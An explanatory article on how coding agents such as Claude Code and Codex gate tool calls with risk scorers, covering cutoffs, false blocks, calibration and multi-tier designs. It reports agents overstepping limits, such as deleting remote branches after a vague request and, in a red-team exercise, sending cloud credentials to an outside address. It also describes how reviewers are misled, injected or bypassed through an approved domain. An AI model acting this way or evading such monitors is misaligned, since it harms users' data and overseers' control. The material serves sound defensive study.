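# Blocking AI agent actions on classifier risk scores: cutoffs, false positives and score drift

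## What it means to gate an agent's actions on a score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools to run commands, edit files, send data to other services and change their settings. During 2026, several widely used coding agents gained an automatic check that happens before those actions run. A second model, the scorer, judges how risky each proposed action is. A software step, the gate, holds the action until the scorer finishes, then runs it, blocks it or asks a person. If the judgement is a number, the gate also needs a cutoff, the score at or above which it blocks.

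A gate can block an agent's action because a language model cannot run anything itself. According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, known as a tool call, with the name of a tool and the arguments to use. A separate program reads the request, performs the operation and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. The loop repeats until the model stops making tool calls. In each round, the gate acts after the model emits the request and before the program carries it out. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes an event that lets outside software block a tool call before it executes. Developers cannot gate some tools this way. Anthropic runs web search, for example, on its own servers, and the search has usually finished by the time a developer's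 program receives the request.

### One deletion, from proposal to block

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of 25 March 2026, describes an incident from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, a branch is a separate line of work, and a remote branch sits on a shared server where colleagues may depend on it. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete every match.

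With a gate in place, the command to delete remote branches does not run immediately. The program around the agent first compares it with fixed rules written by the user or an administrator, and a match usually decides whether the command runs. The program then allows actions that only read, and most edits inside the project folder. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code manual, describes this order. Deleting remote branches fits neither exemption, so the program sends the command to the scorer (Anthropic calls it a "classifier") along with the user's messages. The scorer is given a list of actions to block. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quoted an entry from the list that includes "deleting remote branches" among destructive Git operations.

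A clear instruction from the user can override an entry like that one. Here the instruction was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. If the scorer returns 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.50, the gate blocks the command. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route, such as asking which branches the user meant. Both numbers are invented, since Claude Code's scorer returns only "block" or "allow".

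The same command would have been acceptable if the user had listed the branches by name and asked for their deletion on the server. The score depends on whether the action fits what the user authorised, so the command alone isn't enough to determine it. Anthropic interprets authorisation strictly. A user who writes "you can force-push" (overwrite a branch's shared history) without naming the branch has not authorised a force-push to any branch. A gate therefore treats unauthorised actions as harmful, even if nothing else is wrong with them. The agent may take such an action because it is overeager, has misjudged what the command would affect, has been hijacked by text planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic lists all four causes and prescribes blocking the action in every case, so the gate does not have to work out which cause applies.

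Other safeguards work alongside the gate. A fixed permission rule also acts before a command runs, but it compares the command with a pattern written in advance and ignores what the user asked for. A sandbox limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, but doesn't assess whether the command should run. After-the-fact monitoring examines the record of finished actions, so it can reveal a deleted branch but cannot prevent the deletion. Products combine these safeguards. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, which announces a similar feature in the Cursor code editor, describes a system that applies a list of pre-approved commands first and a sandbox second, then sends only the remaining calls to the scorer.

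Willison trusts a sandbox more than a model's verdicts because its network restrictions are deterministic. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* partly supports this view. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A scorer that checks for the user's authorisation would not flag the transfer, because the user supplied the instruction, but a closed network would stop it. Sandboxes can also let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could send data only to approved addresses, but one of those was Anthropic's own. An outside party showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account at that address.

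### Why products moved from human approval to a scorer

Earlier coding agents relied on the user as the gate. Claude Code asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97%.

Even a diligent reviewer would approve nearly all commands, since most are routine. But users reject 39% of the plans of work that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they review commands less attentively. The gap probably overstates the inattention, because people turn down plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. A trial with paid testers also suggested inattention.

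Many users had stopped answering the prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Many of those rules covered an interpreter such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the same habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always let the agent launch another copy of itself in its unrestricted "yolo" mode. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, attribute these habits to fatigue, since people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

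For most users, then, the realistic alternative to a scorer is a distracted approver or no check at all. Anthropic concedes that switching to a scorer is arguably worse for anyone who reads every command carefully. The companies also have a commercial reason to prefer the scorer, because an agent that seldom stops gets more done. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stop for a person roughly 200 times less often under the new arrangement than under manual approval.

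The change took less than a year. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, offered auto mode to Team plan customers as a research preview, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode* (2026) reported the launch on 24 March. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues, writing on 30 April, dated its release to the previous week. Cursor's feature, also called Auto-review, is now the default for new users. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and in late October announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations under a health-privacy configuration.

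### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

A gate either blocks an action or lets it run, and the action is either harmful or acceptable, so there are four possible outcomes. Blocking a harmful action and running an acceptable one are both correct. Blocking an acceptable action is a false block, or false positive, and letting a harmful one run is a miss, or false negative.

The table below lists 20 invented actions, sorted by score. The last column shows what a careful reviewer who knew all the facts would conclude about each action, but a gate in actual use has only the scores.

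| Score | Proposed action | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Send the project's passwords to an unknown web address | Harmful |
| 0.85 | Alter the live customer database, unasked | Harmful |
| 0.75 | Overwrite the history of a branch the user named for it | Acceptable |
| 0.65 | Delete remote branches after "clean up old branches" | Harmful |
| 0.55 | Install a package the user asked for by name | Acceptable |
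| 0.45 | Restart a test server the agent itself started | Acceptable |
| 0.40 | Push new work to the session's own branch | Acceptable |
| 0.35 | Cancel the job whose name looks closest to the user's description | Harmful |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | Twelve routine commands, such as running tests | Acceptable |

Four of the 20 actions are harmful, so the base rate, the share of all judged actions that are harmful or unauthorised, is 20%. With the cutoff at 0.50, the gate blocks the five highest-scoring actions, three of which are harmful. The other two are false blocks. There are 16 acceptable actions, so the false-block rate is 2/16, or 12.5%. The gate misses one of the four harmful actions, the job cancellation, so the miss rate is 25%. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, or 75% here. Precision, the share of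 blocked actions that were correctly blocked, is 3/5, or 60%.

Precision and the false-block rate are easy to confuse. In this example, the gate blocked two acceptable actions. The false-block rate divides those two mistakes by all 16 acceptable actions, which gives one in eight. Precision is the share of blocks that were correct. Two of the five blocks were mistakes, so precision is three in five.

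Now lower the cutoff to 0.35 and leave everything else alone.

| | Cutoff 0.50 | Cutoff 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 3 | 4 |
| Misses | 1 | 0 |
| False blocks | 2 | 4 |
| Acceptable actions run | 14 | 12 |
| False-block rate | 12.5% | 25% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 0% |
| Precision | 60% | 50% |

The gate now blocks the job cancellation, but it also blocks the server restart and the push, neither of which did any harm. Each column is an operating point, the pair of false-block rate and miss rate that a cutoff produces. No cutoff eliminates both kinds of error on this set, because overwriting the branch was acceptable but scored higher than two of the harmful actions.

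The best cutoff is not necessarily 0.50, the midpoint of the scale. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter, where a 50% cutoff works poorly if only 0.01% of email is spam or if losing a genuine message is worse than letting spam through. Which error matters more depends on the application, not on the model, according to course notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne.

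A coding agent's gate is likely to have a base rate far below the invented 20%. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280, and the scorer reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. If all seven denials were correct and the scorer missed no bad actions, the base rate among reviewed actions was about 1%. The same seven are 0.07% of all 10,000 actions, so a reader comparing two products has to check which total each company divided by.

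A block rate counts both correct and mistaken blocks, so it doesn't measure error. Gomes and McPeak, for example, report that Cursor's scorer blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. To find out how many of those blocks were mistaken, a person or a trusted process has to decide afterwards which actions were acceptable.

AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures the scorer's performance without depending on a particular cutoff. The curve plots recall against the false-block rate as the cutoff moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores above a randomly chosen acceptable one. The invented set has 4 harmful actions and 16 acceptable ones, which make 64 such pairs. The two highest-scoring harmful actions score above all 16 acceptable ones, the branch deletion above 15 and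 the job cancellation above 12, so the AUROC is 59/64, or about 0.92. A scorer that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.0.

AUROC is useful for comparing scorers, but according to EPFL's notes, it does not indicate which cutoff to use. It also does not guarantee that an existing cutoff still works. If every score in the table is halved, the ranking is unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.92. But the highest score is now 0.475, so a gate with a cutoff of 0.50 blocks nothing.

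A scorer that returns only a verdict, as Claude Code's does, produces no scores to rank and has no cutoff to adjust. It still has a false-block rate and a miss rate, and its developers change these rates by rewording its instructions. Anthropic did this with the first of its two checks, which it instructed to "err on the side of blocking".

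## How the scorer produces its number

A scorer's output depends on both its model and the input it receives. Anthropic and OpenAI made nearly opposite choices about what input to give their scorers. The first version of OpenAI's scorer for Codex returned a number from 0 to 100, while Anthropic's scorer for Claude Code returns only a verdict.

### What the scorer receives

Claude Code passes its scorer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's own prose and everything the tools return. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the scorer to allow an action, for instance by claiming that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion earlier. It removes tool outputs because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's secret settings to a web address and the agent obeys, the scorer doesn't receive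 the file but can still block the transfer, because the user didn't ask for it.

The scorer cannot trace where the details of an action came from. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never gave that name, the scorer cannot distinguish a job the agent found in a query result from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this limitation to make the scorer resistant to prompt injection.

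The company also tried other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made the scorer worse on a set of 52 real overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and includes more of the agent's framing. Passing only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the scorer blocked actions that users had plainly requested. With so few test cases, small differences between variants would mean little.

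When an agent writes a script and then runs it, the scorer can judge the script's contents because writing the file was also a tool call. A script that was already in the project is harder to judge, since its text would enter the transcript only as the output of a file read. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so whatever the second agent does looks authorised. Claude Code therefore also runs the scorer when the work is handed over, while the user's request is still in the transcript.

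Codex's reviewer receives more input. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, it sees user messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The first version of the code, *Add guardian approval MVP* (2026), used the reviewer's early name, "guardian". According to a comment in that code, tool outputs are included because the reviewer often needs both the agent's query and the evidence it returned to decide whether an action is justified. In one of the accompanying tests, a user asks the agent to check whether a repository is public and to push a documentation fix if needed. The agent runs the query, reports that the repository is public and asks to push. Without the tool outputs, a scorer would have at most the agent's own report as evidence that the repository is public.

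The extra material has to fit within a budget. The first version allowed about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of conversation and another 10,000 of tool evidence. It shortened any single tool entry to about 1,000 tokens by replacing the middle with a marker, and OpenAI instructed the reviewer to be more cautious when text was missing. Lin reports in *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget* that the program replaced the entire transcript with a one-line placeholder whenever the user's messages alone exceeded the budget. The reviewer could then see a network request without the tool call that explained it. Lin's fix keeps a shortened transcript instead.

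Codex's reviewer reads tool outputs, which also exposes it to the planted text that Anthropic keeps away from its own reviewer. To defend against this, OpenAI instructs the reviewer to treat the transcript and tool results as untrusted evidence and to ignore any commands inside them. Such instructions can fail, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The agent's own arguments are also a risk. An early revision, Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (2026), stopped passing the agent's justification to the reviewer as raw context for a retry. OpenAI now advises developers who build their own reviewers to supply the exact action and only the context needed to evaluate it.

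Codex's reviewer is itself an agent running in a read-only sandbox, so it can also look things up. For example, it could open a file that a command would overwrite. Such checks can recover facts that truncation removed, but OpenAI notes that the reviewer rarely makes them. They also take time, and the first version denied any request whose review lasted more than 90 seconds.

### Scores the model computes

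Language models generate text one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If a scorer must answer "yes" (block) or "no" (allow), its developer can read the two probabilities and turn them into a score:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.24 and "no" has 0.72, the score is 0.24/0.96, or 0.25. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.04, which belongs to other tokens. The score can distinguish between two actions that would both receive a "no". If they score 0.02 and 0.45, for example, the developer can put the cutoff between them.

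Claude Code's first check outputs a single yes-or-no token, so it computes these probabilities, but Anthropic describes acting only on the answer. Developers who use a closed model through a provider's interface may be unable to get the probabilities. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) could not vary the cutoff for the closed models they tested in *SAFETY SENTRY* because the providers' interfaces did not expose the necessary values.

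The score is the chance that the model writes "yes", which may differ from the chance that the action is harmful. The two match only if the score has a property called probability calibration, which means, for example, that about a quarter of the actions scored 0.25 turn out to be harmful. Adding "err on the side of blocking" to the prompt would probably raise the score of many borderline actions without making any of them more dangerous.

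A trained classifier gives a score more directly. Its developer collects actions that people have labelled harmful or acceptable, then adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit the labels. The model converts each action and its context into a list of numbers, *h*. A final layer multiplies them by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

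score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The usual training penalty is −log(score) for a harmful example and −log(1 − score) for an acceptable one. If the model cannot distinguish between 100 examples and 20 of them are harmful, the average penalty is lowest when it gives them all 0.20. Training therefore pushes each score towards the fraction of similar examples in the training set that are harmful, which may differ from the fraction in deployment.

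A classifier's score can greatly overstate the probability of harm when harmful actions are rarer in use than in the examples used for calibration. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on examples of which half are harmful, so a score of 0.80 means odds of 4:1 that an action is harmful. If only 1% of actions are harmful in use, and harmful and acceptable actions otherwise look the same as before, the starting odds drop from 1:1 to 1:99. The same score then means odds of 4:99, or a probability of about 4%. The classifier may still be useful because it ranks the actions in the same order.

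A linear probe applies the same arithmetic to the agent's internal states. As the agent composes a tool call, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies the activations from one layer by learned weights and adds up the results. This adds little computation because the agent has already produced the activations. The probe's score is as fine-grained as a classifier's, and the same warning about training frequencies applies. The developer needs access to the agent's internals, which most people who rent a closed model don't have. The probe's weights are also fitted to one version of the agent, so an update to the agent can make the scores less accurate. Anthropic uses the term "prompt-injection probe" for a check that scans tool outputs in Claude Code, but its description does not mention internal states.

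### Scores the model writes

Asking a language model for a number is simpler. The model writes "85" as it would write any other text, usually in a structured answer that includes a reason. This works with any rented model. The model may not use all 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. If it writes only multiples of five, it uses at most 21 values, and moving the cutoff from 81 to 84 doesn't change which actions are blocked.

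OpenAI's Guardrails library is a set of checks that developers can add to their own agents. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes one that uses a language model to judge whether a proposed tool call fits the user's goal. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money to an unknown recipient, the check should block the transfer. The model returns a description of the action, a flag and a confidence between 0 and 1 that the action is misaligned. The developer sets the minimum confidence that triggers a block, which is 0.7 in the example configuration.

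OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, AUROC was 0.993, and the check could catch 98.6% of the misaligned cases at a false-block rate of 1%. A developer who copies the example's cutoff of 0.7 cannot find its error rates in the published results. The results also do not show whether 70% of the cases with a confidence of 0.7 were misaligned. Even if they were, that figure would not carry over to ordinary traffic, where misaligned actions are much less common than in the test.

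GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the test, shows how a score can rank conversations well and still be too coarse for a strict cutoff. Its AUROC was 0.943, but its recall was zero at a 1% false-block rate. At 80% recall, its precision was 98.2%, which means about seven or eight false blocks among the 500 acceptable conversations, or roughly 1.5%. The most likely explanation for such a steep drop in recall between these two false-block rates is a tie at the top of the scale. If the model gave its highest confidence to most of the misaligned cases and also to seven or eight acceptable ones, no cutoff could separate them, and the developer would have to block the whole group or none of it.

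### The Codex cutoff of 80 and what replaced it

The first Codex reviewer also wrote its score. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, a profile of a Codex developer's work, dates the change that introduced the reviewer to 7 March 2026. That change, *Add guardian approval MVP*, required the reviewer to return a structured answer containing a risk level (low, medium or high), a risk score from 0 to 100, a rationale and a list of evidence. The program approved the action if the score was below 80 and denied it otherwise.

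The program used only the numeric score to decide whether to approve an action. A comment in the code equates scores below 80 with low and medium risk, but nothing required the reviewer's risk level and score to agree. The program would have approved an action rated "high" with a score of 75 and denied one rated "low" with a score of 85. It also recorded a score of 100 when a review timed out or returned an unusable answer, so a 100 could mean either a dangerous action or a failed review. The reviewer used GPT-5.4 where it was available and otherwise used the model running the agent. The cutoff was the same for every model, although an 80 from one model might not indicate the same risk as an 80 from another.

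The summary of the change gives no reason for choosing 80. If the score were a probability of harm, that cutoff would imply that a false block is four times as bad as a miss, which seems unlikely for a security check. OpenAI probably meant 80 as the point where "high risk" begins. A follow-up, *prompt changes to guardian*, made the link explicit by telling the reviewer to score clear destruction or exfiltration at 80 or above. The prompt then specified which side of the cutoff certain actions belonged on, so the score worked more like a verdict than a measurement. The developers listed a run on "selected examples" as their test of this revision.

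*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, describes a version merged on 13 March that still returned a numerical risk score. By 10 April, when *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) documented the output format, it had four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) instead of a number, and a separate rating of user authorisation (unknown, low, medium or high). Neither Vaughan nor Trębacz and colleagues, in their account of the system at the end of April, give a reason for the change.

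*Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on 16 April OpenAI also replaced the general GPT-5.4 label for the reviewer's model with a separate name, codex-auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues still described the model as GPT-5.4 two weeks later, so the new name did not necessarily mean a newly trained scorer.

Ordered levels separate cases less finely than a number. Four levels leave only three places for a cutoff that blocks some actions and allows others. "Critical" is worse than "high" by an unspecified amount, and no level corresponds to a probability. However, a developer can define each level in words, and a person can check whether an action meets the definition, which is hard to do for the difference between scores of 78 and 81. Some software does not convert categories into numbers. *gpt oss safeguard*, a page in the documentation of a guardrail library from Mozilla.ai,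 covers an OpenAI model that answers only "violation" or "safe". According to the page, the library leaves the score field empty because the verdict is "not a calibrated probability".

### Severity and authorisation

The new Codex format rates severity and authorisation separately. Severity is how much damage an action could do, which depends on the command and the systems it touches. Deleting a production database is equally destructive whether or not the owner requested it. Authorisation depends on what the user asked for, as with the branch deletion earlier.

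The first Codex reviewer had to use one number for both an action's potential damage and whether the user had asked for it. OpenAI told the reviewer that an explicit request for the exact action "materially lowers risk", though not enough to excuse clear exfiltration or system damage. *prompt changes to guardian* went further and told it to mark an explicitly requested action as low or medium risk. The score could therefore fall even though the potential damage was unchanged.

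| Proposed action | Severity | Authorisation | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder of old logs the user never mentioned | Medium | Low | 60 |
| Delete the live customer database, which the user named | Critical | High | 60 |

A cutoff of 80 allows both actions, and a cutoff of 50 blocks both. One company might want to allow the database deletion because the owner explicitly asked for it, but block the clean-up because nobody requested it. Another might allow the clean-up but require a person to confirm the deletion of any live database. No cutoff on the merged score can enforce either policy, because both actions have the same score.

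Merging the two ratings into one score also makes mistakes harder to diagnose. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the scorer had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the scorer treated this as permission to force-push. Separate ratings would show high severity beside an inflated authorisation, so a developer would know which part to fix, but a single score of 40 would not reveal this. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

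A gate must still combine the two ratings into one decision. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives the rule in general terms: the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with enough user authorisation. A user can override a denial for one retry of the exact action, but OpenAI sends the retry back through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action.

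The reviewer returns the outcome and the two levels together, so the levels seem to explain the decision more than they determine it. An operator can rewrite the policy text but has no number to adjust. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, August 2026) lists this as a limitation, since the reviewer approves or rejects without a confidence score that anyone could calibrate.

### Safety Sentry's adjustable cutoff

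Chen and colleagues' scorer, Safety Sentry, is a small language model that keeps an adjustable number while separating whether an action is harmful in itself from whether it is appropriate for this user. These two questions are much like those in the Codex format. Safety Sentry is meant to refuse actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, ask a person about permissible actions whose purpose or target is unclear, and let the rest execute.

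The model first writes a short piece of reasoning and then one of three special tokens, one for each verdict. The program reads the probabilities of all three. If "refuse" is the most probable, the action is refused whatever the cutoff. Otherwise the program compares only the other two:

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

The action runs if *q* is at or above the cutoff and goes to a person otherwise. Raising the cutoff therefore makes this gate stricter, whereas raising a cutoff on a risk score makes a gate more lenient. For example, if the probabilities are 0.45 for execute, 0.30 for ask and 0.25 for refuse, *q* is 0.60. The action then runs with a cutoff of 0.50 and goes to a person with a cutoff of 0.68.

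Because the cutoff doesn't apply to refusals, an operator who lowers it to get fewer interruptions can't accidentally switch refusals off. But *q* also ignores how close the model came to refusing. Suppose the probabilities are 0.41 for execute, 0.20 for ask and 0.39 for refuse. Execute is the most likely option, and *q* is 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.20), or 0.67. With a cutoff of 0.65, the action runs without anyone being asked, despite the 0.39 probability of refusal.

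Chen and colleagues built their data by running agents on nine real business applications, including a password manager, a ticketing system and an email server, and added cases from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. On 1,436 test cases with a cutoff of 0.68, Safety Sentry chose the right verdict 91.0% of the time. It chose "ask" for 5.1% of the actions it should have executed and "execute" for 5.0% of those it should have asked about. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 72.7% of the time.

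Safety Sentry was trained on thousands of cases labelled under the same scheme, while the systems it was compared with had only a prompt, so much of its 18-point lead may come from that training. On the email server, which was kept out of training, the lead shrank to less than five points (85.4% against 80.8%). The share of actions that should have run but triggered an unnecessary question rose to 16.5%.

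Another experiment tested how user preferences affect accuracy, using pairs of identical actions. The researchers added a note to one action in each pair, describing a user preference that changed the correct verdict. One user might want to confirm every permanent change, for example, while another might have approved routine edits in advance. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the notes to 56.5% with them, while Safety Sentry's fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%. When the researchers retrained Safety Sentry without examples containing these notes, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 74.3% on test cases with notes, but by less than two points on cases without them. A scorer can apparently learn to recognise dangerous actions fairly well without learning to account for what a particular user has allowed.

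The most balanced cutoff also varied by application. It was 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for the ticketing system. Chen and colleagues found each value by minimising the sum of the two error rates, which counts a leaked password the same as a misfiled ticket. The differences therefore reflect how the scores fell on each service, although the paper interprets them as riskier services needing stricter settings. An operator who cares more about one kind of error would have to move the cutoff.

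## From score to decision, and what a wrong block costs

The cutoff applies only to actions that reach the scorer. Most never do, because the gate first settles routine cases with checks that use less compute.

### The order of checks

Claude Code checks the user's fixed rules before the exemptions for reads and project edits, and the first check that applies decides the outcome. A rule can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt, but Anthropic limits allow rules. Writes to the folder that holds the agent's own settings go to the scorer even if a rule allows them, and no allow rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home directory. Most edits inside the project folder skip the scorer because the user can review them later through version control. That leaves shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder for the scorer.

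Fixed rules match only text, so a rule that requires a prompt before "git push" misses "git -C <dir> push", which pushes from another folder. Allow rules can match too much, and even a narrow one can let through a destructive argument that its writer didn't foresee. Claude Code therefore suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one covering all of Python, while auto mode is on. Narrow rules still apply unless the user changes a setting to send all shell commands to the scorer, which slows each command.

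In Codex, actions that the sandbox permits run without review, and the reviewer sees only requests to go beyond it. The configuration that OpenAI (2026) published for its own staff adds rules that let common read-only commands run outside the sandbox, and a network list that blocks a public text-sharing site outright. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool that comes with a "destructive" label always needs approval, even if it is also labeled read-only.

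If the scorer returns a number, the gate compares it with the cutoff. Claude Code's scorer returns only a verdict, so it relies on ranked rules in its prompt instead of a cutoff. Anthropic sorts these rules into four tiers. "Hard" rules block actions such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for them. "Soft" rules block destructive actions that may be legitimate, unless a written exception applies or the user's request names the exact action.

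An operator who wants a stricter gate writes another rule in plain English instead of lowering a numeric cutoff. A developer's personal exception can override a company-wide soft rule, so a company that wants a firm limit needs a hard rule or, better, a fixed rule that runs before the scorer.

### Two passes in Claude Code

Claude Code's scorer, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, makes up to two passes over an action. In the first, the model is told to lean towards blocking and writes a single token, yes or no. If it writes no, the action runs. If it writes yes, the model gets the same input again with only the final instruction changed, and reasons step by step before it decides. The second pass takes less compute than a fresh review because the system can reuse nearly all of its earlier processing of the input.

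The second pass receives only the actions that the first pass blocked, so it can cancel a block but can't add one. In a hypothetical example, the scorer reviews 1,000 actions, ten of which are harmful.

| | Harmful (10) | Acceptable (990) |
|---|---|---|
| First pass flags | 9 | 90 |
| Second pass still blocks | 8 | 4 |

The second pass can't stop the one harmful action that the first pass missed, because that action has already run. It also adds a miss of its own by clearing a harmful action that the first pass had caught. Adding a second pass like this can't increase false blocks or reduce misses, so the first pass has to be the strict one. If both passes reviewed every action and either could block it, the second pass could add false blocks and reduce misses instead.

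On real traffic from its own employees, Anthropic found that the second pass cut the false-block rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but added some misses. If nearly all of that traffic was acceptable, only about one action in twelve needed the slow pass. Anthropic presents the design as a way around the trade-off between accuracy and computation. It does ease that trade-off, but reducing false blocks still means more misses.

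### A third outcome between run and block

Some designs give the gate a third option for cases that the scorer cannot settle. Safety Sentry refers them to a person. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can pass, hold or block an action. The gate is designed for harm that accumulates over several steps. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

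DreamGuard's scorer is a small network that keeps a running summary of the task and takes about 25 milliseconds per check. Before each action, it predicts the state the action would lead to and uses that prediction to compute two scores. The hazard score estimates whether the action itself would cause harm. The prefix-risk score estimates whether the run so far is heading towards harm. Its training labels rise as the harmful step approaches, from about 0.26 three steps before to about 0.51 two steps before, then 1 for both the step just before and the harmful step itself.

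The gate smooths the prefix-risk score over time in two ways, with a long-running average *a* and an average over recent steps *r*. It then merges both with the hazard score *h* by a "noisy-or" rule, which in its standard form, leaving out the weights, is:

S = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)(1 − r)

If *h* is 0.2 and the two averages are both 0.4, *S* is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.71, so three weak signals combine into a fairly strong one. The gate blocks the action if *h* reaches the block cutoff. Otherwise, it holds the action if *S* reaches the hold cutoff and lets it pass if not. An action that looks harmless can therefore be held because of what came before it. Lin, Yu and colleagues set both cutoffs from runs known to be safe, and allowed fewer false alarms for block than for hold.

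Lin and colleagues call a hold a conservative intervention, but in their published algorithm it ends the run just as a block does, and their measurements count the two alike. The results therefore show how well DreamGuard raises an alarm, but not whether the middle band saves any work. DreamGuard interrupted 3.7% of safe runs on the benchmark used to set its cutoffs, and between 9.8% and 29.4% on three others with the same cutoffs. In a live test of a GPT-5.1 agent on 100 tasks, safe outcomes on the 48 unsafe tasks rose from 9 without a guard to 35 with DreamGuard, while completed benign tasks fell from 49 to 47 out of 52. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that DreamGuard doesn't suggest a safer alternative to the action it stops.

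In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a scorer that returns one of three outcomes, proceed, update or refuse. An "update" sends written feedback to the agent, which revises its plan and resubmits it, up to three times. This suits prompt injection, where the user's task is legitimate and only the planted instruction should be rejected. They tested the scorer on a Qwen3-32B agent under attack and compared it with an earlier guard, trained to flag unsafe tool calls, in the same feedback loop. The agent completed about 61% of the users' original tasks with the new scorer and about 1% with the earlier guard. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with the new scorer, at 11.6% against 9.8% when the attack was in the user's request and 6.1% against 4.2% when it was in a tool's output.

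Adding the third verdict was not enough to produce that gain. Without the special training, the same scorer model with the same three choices led to completion rates of only 13% and 5%. The revision loops were usually short, with 93% of the 1,885 "update" verdicts leading to a final answer after one revision.

Sending actions with middle-band scores to a person works only if someone is available to answer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, describes a prototype at the self-driving company Nuro in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to an engineer over Slack. At that rate, an agent that proposes 300 actions in a day would generate 30 approval requests. The engineer shelved the prototype when auto mode came out. Claude Code still prompts the user about one class of command, the deletion of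 critical folders. In a terminal, it denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it stops prompting and denies such deletions immediately.

### What happens after a block

Claude Code and Codex normally keep working after a block. The gate returns the refusal to the agent as the result of its tool call. Anthropic adds an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. OpenAI more explicitly forbids Codex from pursuing the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. Codex may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise has to stop and ask the user.

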